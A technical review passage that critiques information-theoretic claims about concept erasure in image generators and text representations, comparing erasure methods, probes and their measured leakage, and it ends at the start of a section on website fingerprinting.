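When the error is zero, every picture reveals whether the prompt named the concept, so the pictures carry one full bit, while the theorem's upper bound is zero. The first dog generator has an error of 0.125, and its pictures carry 0.656 bit, which is above the bound of 0.42 bit. When the error is below about 13%, the bound is lower than the minimum guaranteed by Fano's inequality, so every possible system exceeds the bound. Between 13% and 18%, some systems exceed it and others do not.

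Above 18% error, the theorem is true but of little use. Above 25%, its upper bound on leakage exceeds 1 bit, which is all the information there is about C, so the bound excludes nothing. At chance, the bound is infinite. Fu and colleagues train towards chance and take that score as proof of success, but the theorem places no limit on leakage there.

The proof mistakenly treats Fano's inequality, which gives a lower limit on the information, as an upper limit. The correct upper limit is Hellman and Raviv's, 1 − 2e bits, which falls to zero when the error e is one half. Replacing Theorem 4.2 with this limit would justify the conclusion that Fu and colleagues want, provided that e is the optimal error.

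Other steps in the two preprints have the same problem with the direction of a bound. In the FADE preprint, Fu and colleagues write that the classification error limits the information, and they cite an inequality with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL), the average of log₂(P₁(x)/P₀(x)) over pictures from concept prompts. The divergence is an upper bound on the mutual information, but the error doesn't put an upper bound on the divergence. In the version of the generator that draws occasional kennels and streets, the optimal error is 49% and the pictures carry 0.02 bit, yet the divergence is infinite because a kennel has some probability under one kind of prompt and none under the other.

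A lemma in the SCORE preprint states that if total variation (TV) is at most ε, the information is at most ε log₂(2/ε). The proof relies on Pinsker's inequality, which shows that a small divergence implies a small TV, but not that a small TV implies little information, as the lemma requires. The lemma is still true because the information never exceeds TV, which is a tighter bound. At ε = 0.1, the lemma allows 0.43 bits, but the actual maximum is 0.1 bits.

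A trained discriminator's log loss L gives a lower bound on the information, H(C) − L. The preprint has a theorem that the adversarial loss is an upper bound, on the grounds that this loss corresponds to the discriminator's cross-entropy (the log loss of the previous section). But cross-entropy is not an upper bound on the information, because the best discriminator's cross-entropy is zero when every picture gives the prompt away and the pictures carry 1 bit. It rises to 1 bit when the pictures carry nothing.

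### More pictures for the same discriminator

Even with the correct ceiling, Fu and colleagues would still need the optimal error, and they have only a trained discriminator's. SCORE's Theorem 4.10 addresses a different gap, the one between a classifier's error on a sample and its error on an unlimited supply of fresh pictures. It is a result from learning theory that uses the *VC dimension* of a set of classifiers, which is the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. Flexible sets have a high VC dimension. If the sample is large compared with this number, the two errors are nearly the same for every classifier in the set.

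A VC bound can rule out luck and memorisation as explanations for a classifier's score, but it does not compare the classifier with better ones outside the set it covers. Suppose each picture shows a kennel and a sun, which are on the same side exactly when the prompt mentions a dog. Six rules look at one object at most: answer by the kennel's side, answer by the sun's side, the reverse of either, or always give one of the two answers. This set has a VC dimension of 2, and about 35,000 pictures are enough to measure the error of all six rules to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. Each rule's error will be about 50%, and a million more pictures would not change that, even though the two objects' positions together show whether the prompt mentioned a dog.

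A later theorem in the preprint makes the problem worse. It gives the number of samples required for ε-independence as roughly (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension of the discriminators and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Taken literally, the formula lets a developer establish erasure with the fewest samples by using the weakest discriminators, because they have the smallest d. A sample of this size can guarantee that no discriminator in the chosen set performs much better than the best one appears to on the sample, but not that the set contains a good discriminator.

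Training also adjusts the generator over thousands of steps to produce images that this particular discriminator misclassifies. The discriminator's failure is therefore weaker evidence than the failure of a new, larger classifier trained from scratch after the generator is frozen. Even that classifier may not be optimal.

### Two animals, one picture

Developers often want to remove many concepts at once. Theorem 4.18 in the SCORE preprint states that if the pictures carry no information about any one of several concepts, they carry none about the concepts jointly. The proof assumes that the joint information is at most the sum of the separate amounts.

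Imagine a generator whose prompts may mention a dog, a cat, both or neither. Two independent coin tosses decide. The generator draws a kennel if the prompt mentions exactly one of the animals and a lawn otherwise, which makes the picture the *exclusive-or* of the two concepts:

| Dog in prompt | Cat in prompt | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | lawn |
| yes | no | kennel |
| no | yes | kennel |
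| yes | yes | lawn |

Half of the prompts that mention a dog produce a kennel, and so do half of those that don't. The picture therefore carries no information about whether the prompt mentioned a dog. The same reasoning applies to cats, so even the best possible classifier for either animal is exactly at chance. But the picture shows whether the prompt mentioned exactly one of the two animals, which is 1 bit of information about the pair, whereas the theorem implies zero. The same generator is also a counterexample to the preprint's Theorem 4.6.

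The proof has the inequality backwards for independent concepts like these, because the joint information is at least the sum of the parts. Fu and colleagues erase 50 concepts in one experiment. A developer who did the same and checked each concept with its own discriminator would not have tested combinations. Testing them would require a discriminator that guesses all the concepts together.

The table also shows why a result for one set of prompts may not carry over to another. If a tester uses only prompts that don't mention cats, only the first two rows remain, and a kennel always means a dog. The optimal accuracy for dogs rises from 50% to 100%, even though the model hasn't changed. Mutual information depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts. Lemma 3.3 in the SCORE preprint generalizes from the tested prompts to all prompts without justification.

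In practice, the untested prompts are paraphrases and deliberate attacks. Fu and colleagues say older methods often failed to block indirect requests such as "a four-legged pet that barks". They report that adversarial rephrasings succeeded 2.3% of the time against SCORE, compared with 18.5% and 25.7% for two earlier methods. That is still several times the 0.4% they report for ordinary prompts, and they acknowledge that very novel paraphrases may bring back traces of a concept.

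### A cat for every dog

The headline results of both preprints are detection rates, not measures of discrimination. Fu and colleagues report a rate they call concept accuracy, which is the share of pictures from concept prompts in which a recogniser still finds the concept. The detection rate is 0.4% for SCORE. For FADE, it is 0.4% for celebrities and zero in 500 pictures of supposedly erased objects, down from 99% for the original model. Zero in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

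The 0.4% figure is a detection rate, and calling it "accuracy" is confusing. It means only that dogs have almost vanished from the pictures. If a two-way classifier guessed the prompt with 0.4% accuracy, reversing its answers would give the right prompt 99.6% of the time.

A generator that draws a cat for every dog prompt has a detection rate of zero for dogs. But if no other prompt produces a cat, the pictures show exactly which prompts asked for a dog. Even if one in ten of the other prompts also produces a cat, the best possible classifier is right 95% of the time and the pictures carry 0.76 bit of information. Conversely, a generator that draws a dog for every prompt has a detection rate of 100%, but its pictures carry no information about the prompt.

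If TV is small, the detection rates for the two kinds of prompt must be close. But TV can be large even when the rates are close, because the outputs may differ in some other way, such as the number of cats. So low detection rates can't confirm the claim about mutual information, however low they are.

The detection rate is nevertheless the usual measure in this field. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, define the "erasure rate" as the fraction of pictures in which a yes-or-no detector does not find the concept. This is sensible for most purposes. The person who typed the prompt already knows what it said, so there is no point in hiding it from them. An artist who objects to imitations of her style cares about whether the imitations appear. Independence would matter if a third party saw the picture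 and wanted to infer the prompt. Independence also guarantees suppression when the comparison prompts never produce the concept, which is how Fu and colleagues use it. Their adversarial training does seem to help, since SCORE's detection rate for objects rises from 0.4% to 8.1% without it.

Detection rates also have defects, some of which show up when researchers look at what replaced the erased concept. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, compared methods for erasing celebrities and counted how many of the resulting pictures contained a detectable face. With ESD, an early fine-tuning method, only 66% to 74% did, so part of its low recognition rate came from pictures without a face. If prompts for other people always produced a face, an observer could also use the missing faces to guess, with at least 63% accuracy, whether a prompt asked for an erased celebrity.

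The recogniser can also be wrong. Farashah and colleagues erased nudity from a version of FLUX, and a body-part detector still flagged 48% of the pictures on one set of adversarial prompts. They looked at flagged pictures from their tests and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. A second model, trained to judge whether an image is safe, flagged 16% of the same set.

### When a different input brings the concept back

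A low detection rate may mean that a model can no longer draw a dog, or only that it doesn't draw one when asked in the usual way, and the pictures alone aren't enough to tell which. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even when given a meaningless string of letters, so a model that has lost the concept of a dog should still produce a coherent picture without one, as would a model that has learned to steer away from the concept.

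The experiments used seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to try to separate the two possibilities. The concepts to erase were ten kinds of object, including a church, a parachute and a breed of spaniel, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. UCE and RECE rewrite weights with a formula. ESD fine-tunes the model to avoid the concept, either in the layers that connect text to picture (ESD-x) or more widely (ESD-u). Gradient ascent trains the model to be less likely to make pictures of the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to generate the concept better, then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back, then trains the model against them.

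For each edited model, they measured how often an image classifier recognised the erased concept, first with ordinary prompts and then under several probes. One probe, *textual inversion*, fits a new text input to example pictures of the concept without changing the model. A second searches for adversarial prompts. In a third, the unedited model begins a picture and the edited model finishes it. The last column below gives the recognition rate for other concepts that the methods should have left intact.

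| Method | Ordinary prompts | Textual inversion | Adversarial prompts | Finishing a picture after 10 of 50 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
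| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

On ordinary prompts, all seven models have similar detection rates, below 5%. Textual inversion brings the concept back in 71.2% of pictures from the UCE model but only 6.3% of those from STEREO. The UCE figure is not far from the 78% that the unedited model reaches in the picture-finishing test. The ranking also depends on the probe. RECE does well against adversarial prompts and badly against textual inversion, while STEREO does worst when finishing a picture that another model began.

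Textual inversion learns from pictures of the concept, so it could itself supply the missing knowledge. The same procedure recovers almost nothing from the gradient-ascent model, which is evidence that the pictures don't fully explain the recovery. However, the gradient-ascent model and STEREO both draw unrelated concepts much less recognisably than the UCE model does, so some of their resistance may be a reduced ability to draw. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between resisting reactivation and retaining other abilities that current methods still face.

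Other probes in the study are harder to interpret. When Lu and colleagues blanked out the middle of a picture and had each model fill it in, the classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results for every method. But the classifier was applied to the whole picture, including the part the testers had supplied. Another probe added extra noise while the model was drawing, and the testers kept the best of 24 attempts for each prompt. For UCE this gave a rate of 21.9%. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of showing the concept, about two thirds of the prompts would succeed at least once in 24 attempts, so selection alone could account for the increase.

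The study distinguishes between methods that steer generation away from a concept and methods that destroy the model's ability to produce it. UCE and ESD mostly steer, gradient ascent mostly destroys, and task vectors and STEREO fall somewhere between. During erasure, gradient ascent and task vectors tend to settle on one consistent replacement for the concept, while ESD gives more varied pictures. A consistent replacement is easy to recognise, so the methods that remove the most knowledge may leave pictures that reveal the prompt quite clearly, although Lu and colleagues did not test this.

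The information in a model's outputs can be completely unrelated to the knowledge in the model. A developer could add a switch that returns a grey square for every prompt. The outputs would then carry no information about any concept, but the model would retain all its knowledge. A model never trained on dogs might draw the same strange shape whenever a prompt mentioned one. A classifier could then use the shape to identify those prompts, even though the model had no knowledge of dogs. A discriminator at chance is evidence about the outputs for the tested prompts, but it provides very little evidence about what the weights could produce from other inputs.

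### An equilibrium with an unlimited discriminator

TEA applies the discriminator to the text rather than the pictures. A text encoder converts each prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment (a *token*), and an image generator makes a picture from those vectors. Farashah and colleagues train only the encoder and leave the generator unchanged. They pair prompts that contain the concept with harmless *anchor* prompts that describe a similar scene, and train the encoder until a discriminator can't separate the two groups. The training takes about five seconds. On three sets of adversarial prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average rate of successful attacks falls from 93% to 1.1%.

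The method has a cleaner theoretical basis than FADE or SCORE. The generator sees a prompt only through its vectors, so its pictures can't reveal more about the prompt than the vectors do. The first result in the paper gives a bound on the detection rate:

detection rate for concept prompts ≤ detection rate for anchor prompts + ½ d.

Here ½ d is the largest difference, over a chosen set of classifiers, in how often a classifier labels members of the two groups "concept". If the set contains every classifier, ½ d is the total variation distance. The proof requires the set to include classifiers that compute the probability that the frozen generator will draw the concept from given vectors and compare it with a threshold. The inequality supports the inference from poor discrimination to a low detection rate.

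An appendix shows that the training game has an equilibrium at which concept prompts and anchor prompts have identical distributions of vectors. Against the best discriminator, the encoder's objective equals −1 bit plus the divergence between the concept distribution and the average of the concept and anchor distributions. This divergence is zero only when the concept and anchor distributions are identical. The discriminator then outputs one half for every input, and neither the encoder nor the discriminator can improve its objective by changing alone.

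The theorem depends on two assumptions. The more important one is that the discriminator can be any function. In the example of the kennels and suns, a discriminator that can look at only one object does best by answering one half for every picture. The encoder or generator then gains nothing from any change, so training is at equilibrium with the full bit still in the outputs. TEA's discriminator reads one token's vector at a time. Each vector also reflects other words in the prompt, which helps, but the discriminator can't detect a pattern that exists only in the relation between two vectors.

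Farashah and colleagues retrained the encoder with the discriminator applied only to the words that named the concept. On one set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate was 28.3%, compared with 1.2% when the discriminator was applied to every token. They attribute the difference to the encoder spreading information about the concept across the other tokens, where the image generator can still use it.

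The other assumption, a demanding one, is that some encoder makes the two distributions identical while keeping the anchors' vectors within a set distance of the originals. The training set for nudity has 50 concept prompts with five anchors each. If all 250 anchors are different and equally likely, each concept prompt has five times the probability of an anchor. An encoder gives a prompt the same vectors every time, so an exact match would require at least five anchors to share each set of vectors. The generator would then be unable to distinguish between harmless prompts with different wording. Even if a suitable encoder exists, the theorem proves only that there is an equilibrium, and five seconds of training may not reach it.

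To check the result, Farashah and colleagues average each prompt's vectors and train a linear classifier to separate concept prompts from anchors. They convert its error ε into a score, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 at chance and 2 for perfect separation. TEA lowers the score at every layer of the encoder, most strongly in the last ones. When they compare the same concept prompts with unrelated captions, the score stays close to 2. So a linear classifier can still separate concept prompts from ordinary captions almost perfectly, and TEA only makes them harder to separate from the matched anchors used in training.

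Half of this score equals 2â − 1, where â is the linear classifier's accuracy. This value can only underestimate the total variation distance, but the bound on the detection rate requires an upper limit on how well the classifiers in its set can perform. That set includes classifiers that predict what a large image generator will draw, whereas a linear classifier on averaged vectors can find only differences along a single direction.

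## Text representations with an attribute removed

A language model can turn a text into a *representation*, a vector (a list of numbers) that other programs use as input. BERT, an older model that researchers still use to test erasure methods, represents a short biography as 768 numbers. An employer could train a classifier on such vectors to sort applicants by occupation. But the vectors also reveal whether a biography describes a man or a woman. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained probes (here, small neural networks) to predict gender from BERT's vectors, and the probes were 99.4% accurate.

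Developers who want to keep gender out of later decisions try to remove it from the vectors, then train probes to check whether the removal worked. Let C be the attribute, X₀ the original vector and X the vector after the attempted removal.

### A new probe on a frozen encoder

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the kind of adversarial training that developers later applied to image generators. They trained a text encoder on tasks such as predicting a tweet's sentiment. At the same time, they trained an adversary to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the encoder's output vector, and trained the encoder to make those predictions fail. The adversary's accuracy on held-out tweets fell to about chance.

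Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained another classifier on its vectors. The new classifier recovered the attribute with accuracy well above chance. They found the same pattern for several tasks, attributes and datasets, and advised developers not to rely on adversarial training to remove an attribute.

The adversary approximates the Bayes-optimal classifier poorly because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. Suppose the encoder stores gender in the sign of one number, positive for men. Once the adversary learns this rule, the encoder can lower its loss by swapping the signs, which makes the adversary wrong until it learns the new rule. If the encoder swaps the signs as fast as the adversary learns them, the adversary's accuracy averages about 50%, although the sign always shows the gender. A probe trained after the encoder is frozen would score 100%.

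### Equal means

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) sets a narrower goal that allows a proof. A vector X is *linearly guarded* if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of C has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A linear predictor bases its answer on a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, w·X + b. A loss is convex if its graph against this sum bends upwards, as with squared error and the log loss used in logistic regression.

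X is linearly guarded exactly when its mean is the same for every value of C. To see why equal means are enough, call the common mean μ and take any linear predictor, with score w·x + b. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss on the texts with C = 0 is at least the loss from giving them all the score w·μ + b. The same is true of the texts with C = 1. So always predicting the constant w·μ + b does at least as well as the predictor.

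The guarantee can hold even when the vectors reveal the attribute completely. Suppose C is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X is a single number. X is always 0 when C = 0, and is +1 or −1 equally often when C = 1. The mean of X is zero for both values of C, so X is linearly guarded.

A logistic probe with a nonzero weight w on X has a higher average loss than one with w = 0. With w = 2 and b = 0, for example, the probe gives an 88% chance that C = 1 when X is +1 and a 12% chance when X is −1. Its loss is 0.18 bit in the first case and 3.07 bits in the second, and its average over all texts is 1.31 bits. A probe that always outputs 50% has a loss of 1 bit. Training therefore sets w to zero, and the probe's accuracy is 50%.

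Yet a linear classifier with a threshold set by hand, which predicts C = 1 whenever X is above ½, is right 75% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, because the number of errors is not a convex function of the score. Squaring X gives 0 for one value of C and 1 for the other, so a classifier that uses the square is right 100% of the time. The mutual information between X and C is 1 bit, the maximum possible.

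Belrose and colleagues devised LEACE to make the means equal. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions along which the means differ (only one for an attribute with two values), and then undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear maps (with a constant shift allowed) that equalize the means, LEACE changes the vectors least in average squared distance.

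LEACE makes the class means equal on the data used to fit it, but the means may differ on new texts. A common check is to train a linear probe on the erased vectors and look for a chance-level score. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if the probe uses the same data as LEACE, it scores at chance by construction, so the score is no evidence about other texts.

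### What a given observer can use

One defence of linear erasure is that a 50% score from a logistic probe answers the right question. If a company will only ever apply logistic regression to the vectors, information that logistic regression can't use will never affect its decisions. Xu and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let V be the set of probes available to an observer, each of which assigns a probability r(c|X) to every value of C. The uncertainty left for that observer is the lowest log loss in the set:

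H_V(C|X) = min over r in V of E[ −log₂ r(C|X) ].

*V-information* is the reduction from the uncertainty the same observer has without seeing X:

I_V(X→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|X).

If V contains every possible probe, V-information is the ordinary mutual information. Smaller sets of probes give lower values. In the example with the squares, V-information is zero for logistic probes on X, 0.31 bit for probes that compare X with a threshold and report one probability on each side, and the full 1 bit for logistic probes that receive X².

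Linear guardedness implies that V-information is zero for logistic probes. For more complicated sets of probes, such as neural networks of a given size, nobody has a formula, so a tester has to infer the value from a trained probe. A chance-level score then shows that V-information is zero only if training found the best probe in V. The tester should also check the log loss, which can reveal information that doesn't show up in accuracy.

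Even if V-information is shown to be zero, the result applies only to that set of probes, and an observer who processes X further can go beyond them. Processing X can't increase the mutual information with C, but it can increase V-information. Squaring X does this, and so did later layers in the speech model that Choi and colleagues studied.

The extra processing needed to recover a removed attribute may be simple. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) tested maps that alter a language model's vectors to make toxic continuations harmless. One of these, MiMiC, matches the means and covariances of the toxic and harmless groups. New probes identified toxic prompts from the altered vectors with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the untouched vectors and 50% for chance. MiMiC is invertible, and when Simai and colleagues undid the map and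 retrained the probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Undoing a known map adds no information, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the probes' limits.

The defence is therefore reasonable when the developer controls what happens to the vectors, but much weaker when the developer shares them. He and colleagues consider hospitals that share vectors computed from medical images instead of the images themselves. The hospitals can't know which classifiers a recipient will train, now or in ten years.

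### Matching whole distributions

To protect an attribute against nonlinear probes too, a developer has to match the two groups' entire distributions, not just their means. LEOPARD, Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions, chosen to make the groups look alike. To measure the mismatch, it uses a Gaussian kernel to turn each vector into an infinite list of features, then compares the two groups' average features. The mismatch is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the example above it would be positive, because zeros and ±1s have different averages on features that depend on the size of X.

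Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD on Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. The stronger version of LEOPARD, which applies LEACE first, reduced the accuracy of gender probes from 99.4% to 54.1% when it kept 50 dimensions. Always guessing the more common gender would be 53.5% accurate. With the same 50 dimensions, the accuracy of occupation probes fell from 80.0% to 54.1%. With 150 dimensions, gender accuracy was 55.9% and occupation accuracy was 65.5%.

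If no classifier could predict gender with more than 54.1% accuracy, the representations could contain at most 0.08 bit of information about it, using the ceiling for unequally common values. At 53.5% accuracy, the limit would still be 0.07 bit, because men and women are not equally common in the data.

But the 54.1% comes from small neural networks in a standard software library, and another kind of probe might do better. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained a network with four hidden layers to remove an attribute in a single step. Neural-network probes scored at chance on the resulting vectors, but a *support vector machine*, which classifies a vector by its similarity to selected training examples, scored about 80%. For an attribute with two roughly equally likely values, that accuracy means the vectors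 carry at least 0.27 bit of information about it.

Akbari and colleagues then reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural networks, which now did about as well as the support vector machine. They conclude that the networks had failed because they were hard to train on the original vectors. Unlike Elazar and Goldberg's adversary, these networks were new probes trained on frozen vectors, so a chance-level score can be unreliable even when the encoder is frozen.

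For their main comparisons, they ran ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines) on each set of vectors and reported the highest accuracy. With the best of the earlier methods they compared, which did not include LEOPARD, that accuracy was still 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the data and the type of vector. With their own method, Obliviator, it was close to chance on all three datasets.

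Obliviator minimizes the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances of pairs of smooth functions, one of the vector and one of the attribute. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only when the vector and the attribute are independent. The functions have to be smooth because, in any finite sample, a sufficiently jagged function of the vector will match the attribute by accident. The method alternates between training an encoder to reduce HSIC and rearranging the vectors so that the useful information is easier to keep in the next round.

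Akbari and colleagues also measured accuracy on the training data. A large network can usually memorise labels that have nothing to do with its inputs, as long as the inputs are far enough apart. If it can't fit the labels it was trained on, the vectors of the two groups must overlap closely. They trained a network with five hidden layers at successive stages of erasure, and its accuracy fell to nearly chance on both the training and test data.

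A network's failure to fit even the training labels is stronger evidence of erasure than a chance-level score on new data alone, but the result depends on the network. A lookup table can fit any set of training labels if no two vectors are identical, even when the vectors are independent of the attribute. Akbari and colleagues accept that some classifier will nearly always fit, and say that the tester must choose a reasonable degree of flexibility. The network may also fail to fit because it is hard to train on these vectors, which could explain the earlier chance-level scores too. Akbari and colleagues read their results as full erasure, but acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee for nonlinear erasure is an open problem.

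### How much has to go

Saillenfest and Lemberger's probes lost 26 points of accuracy on occupation in exchange for a near-chance score on gender. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of this kind of loss is unavoidable. If the erased vector is independent of the attribute, the information it keeps about the original vector satisfies

I(X;X₀) ≤ H(X₀|C).

The developer computes X from X₀ alone, so I(X;X₀) equals the information X carries about X₀ and C together, which is I(X;C) + I(X;X₀|C). The first term is zero when erasure is perfect, and the second cannot exceed H(X₀|C).

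The paper assumes finitely many possible vectors, none of which occurs in both groups, so the original vector always reveals the attribute. Then H(X₀|C) is H(X₀) − H(C), and the developer has to give up at least H(C), which is at most 1 bit for an attribute with two values. This is very little compared with what 768 numbers can hold.

An erasure method reaches the limit when X and C together determine the original vector, X₀. Simai and colleagues built their method around this condition. An encoder turns X₀ into a shorter vector, X, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct X₀ from X and the true value of C. Since the decoder receives C separately, X doesn't need to contain it. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between X and C.

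Simai and colleagues define *perfect nonlinear guardedness* as follows: X is independent of C, and no other vector computed from X₀ and independent of C keeps more information about X₀. They prove that independence and perfect reconstruction together guarantee this, because perfect reconstruction makes H(X₀|X,C) zero and so brings the retained information up to its limit. The theorem assumes independence and doesn't show that training produces it, a limitation they acknowledge.

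The method keeps much more of the useful information than earlier methods. The table gives results for BERT's vectors on Bias in Bios. The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the last three from Simai and colleagues. Simai and colleagues used larger probes and a slightly different version of the data, in which the more common gender makes up 53.7%.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
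|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder (Simai) | about 56% | about 74% |

Simai and colleagues also tried other kinds of probe, and accuracy depended on the choice for one dataset of tweets labelled by dialect, which they use as a rough proxy for race. The two dialects are almost equally common. A neural network with four hidden layers predicted the dialect with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0%, and a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar examples with 57.3%. By Fano's inequality, the lowest accuracy implies that at least 0.002 bit of information about dialect remains, and the highest implies at least 0.015 bit, about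 six times as much. Simai and colleagues had chosen a neural network with five layers as their main probe because it was the strongest in their search.

They also tested for independence without any probe. They computed the HSIC between erased vectors and attribute labels on held-out data, then shuffled the labels 500 times and computed it again each time. Shuffled labels are independent of the vectors, so a real value above nearly all of the shuffled ones is evidence of dependence. With the threshold they used, about one test in 20 would detect a dependence by accident. They ran 20 tests at each of three sample sizes:

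| Texts per test | Tests that found dependence, dialect-balanced tweets | Tests that found dependence, second set of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

For the original BERT vectors, all 20 tests found dependence with only 1,000 texts, so the method removed a great deal of it. But some remained on the balanced data, where most tests detected it with 5,000 texts. A tester who had stopped at 1,000 would have found no sign of it.

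In the second set of tweets, 63.1% are in one dialect, and all three alternative kinds of probe had accuracies within one percentage point of that figure. Even if no classifier could do better than 63.1%, the vectors could still carry up to 0.21 bits of the attribute's 0.95 bits.

Simai and colleagues report that HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on the first set of tweets and 67 on the second. These factors can't be converted into bits because, as they prove, two pairs of variables can have equal HSIC and different mutual information. Rescaling a vector changes HSIC but not mutual information.

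### When the attribute and the task are related

Perfect erasure can harm occupation probes even if the unavoidable loss is at most 1 bit. The limit applies to the total information in the vector, and the lost bit may be one that the task needs.

Suppose that a dataset has equally many men and women and only two occupations. Half of the men are surgeons and half are teachers, while 10% of the women are surgeons and 90% are teachers. The original vector shows both gender and occupation. A developer could replace it with one of three new vectors, R, S and T, choosing at random where necessary to get these proportions:

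| New vector | Share of men | Share of women | Occupation if a man | Occupation if a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 50% | 50% | teacher | teacher |
| S | 40% | 40% | surgeon | teacher |
| T | 10% | 10% | surgeon | surgeon |

The new vector is independent of gender, so even the Bayes-optimal classifier for gender is at chance. The new vector also retains as much information as the limit allows, because together with gender it determines the original vector. But the best possible accuracy for occupation drops from 100% to 80%, because the two occupations are equally likely given S.

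No other erasure that makes the vectors independent of gender could do better, because any classifier that uses such vectors labels the same share of men and women as surgeons. The true shares are 50% of men and 10% of women, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 40%, an average of at least 20%. Some of the loss that erasure methods cause on Bias in Bios may therefore result from independence itself, not from a defect in the method.

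Simai and colleagues' theorem avoids this conflict by assuming that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. They examined this assumption with artificial data in which one of three hidden numbers was related to the attribute. As they strengthened the relation, probes for the attribute stayed at chance, but the related number became harder to recover from the vectors after erasure.

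Another weakness of the vectors in the table is that they can reveal gender to an observer who already knows a person's occupation. If this observer sees S, a surgeon must be a man and a teacher must be a woman. Occupation alone leaves 0.85 bit of uncertainty about gender, and occupation together with the new vector leaves 0.60 bit. The conditional information I(C;X|K), where K is the occupation, is therefore 0.25 bit, although I(C;X) is exactly zero.

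He et al. prove that a similar conflict arises in linear erasure. If a developer equalizes the means within each occupation, male and female surgeons share the mean μ₁, and male and female teachers share μ₀. When half of the men and a tenth of the women are surgeons and the rest are teachers, the overall mean is 0.5μ₁ + 0.5μ₀ for men and 0.1μ₁ + 0.9μ₀ for women. These differ by 0.4(μ₁ − μ₀), which is zero only if surgeons and teachers have the same mean, in which case the vectors are linearly guarded against occupation as well. So when the attribute and the task are related, vectors that keep any linear signal for the task can't be linearly guarded against the attribute both overall and within each occupation.

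LEACE equalizes the overall means for men and women, but it can leave a gap between them within occupations. Suppose the erased vector is a single number: 1 for female surgeons, 0.6 for male surgeons, 0 for female teachers and −0.4 for male teachers. If a tenth of the women and half of the men are surgeons, both groups average 0.1, and a logistic probe for gender scores no better than a constant prediction. But a threshold at 0.8 separates female from male surgeons perfectly, and a threshold at −0.2 does the same for teachers.

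The experiments by He and colleagues used vectors computed from images, not text. They took 85 pairs of attributes from a set of celebrity photographs, treated one attribute in each pair as the task and removed the other with LEACE. With all four image models they tried, the removed attribute could still be detected among pictures with the same task label. The usual overall test differed more from a test within each label when the two attributes were more strongly related.

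Another experiment used chest X-rays from a hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat one. After LEACE, a classifier that used the vectors to detect tubes did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. Tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, so this result doesn't prove that the vectors add nothing to what the diagnosis reveals about tubes.

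He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalizes the means within each task label. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

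## Encrypted web traffic and the estimation of the best possible accuracy

Encryption hides the contents of a web page from an eavesdropper, but not the number, timing or direction of the packets that carry it. Tor, a network that sends traffic through several relays to conceal who is visiting which site, makes all its packets the same size but leaves most of the other patterns unchanged. *Website fingerprinting* uses these patterns to work out which site a user visited. Here the concept variable C is the site, and the output X is the *trace*, a list of packet times and directions.

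Defences add dummy packets or delay real ones so that traces from different sites look more alike. Researchers usually test a defence in a "closed world", where the user visits one of perhaps 100 known sites with equal probability. They train a classifier on defended traces and report how far its accuracy falls towards chance, which is 1% for 100 sites. New classifiers repeatedly broke defences that had done well on this test, so researchers began trying to measure the leaked information itself and estimate the best accuracy any classifier could reach.

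### What a wrong guess can reveal

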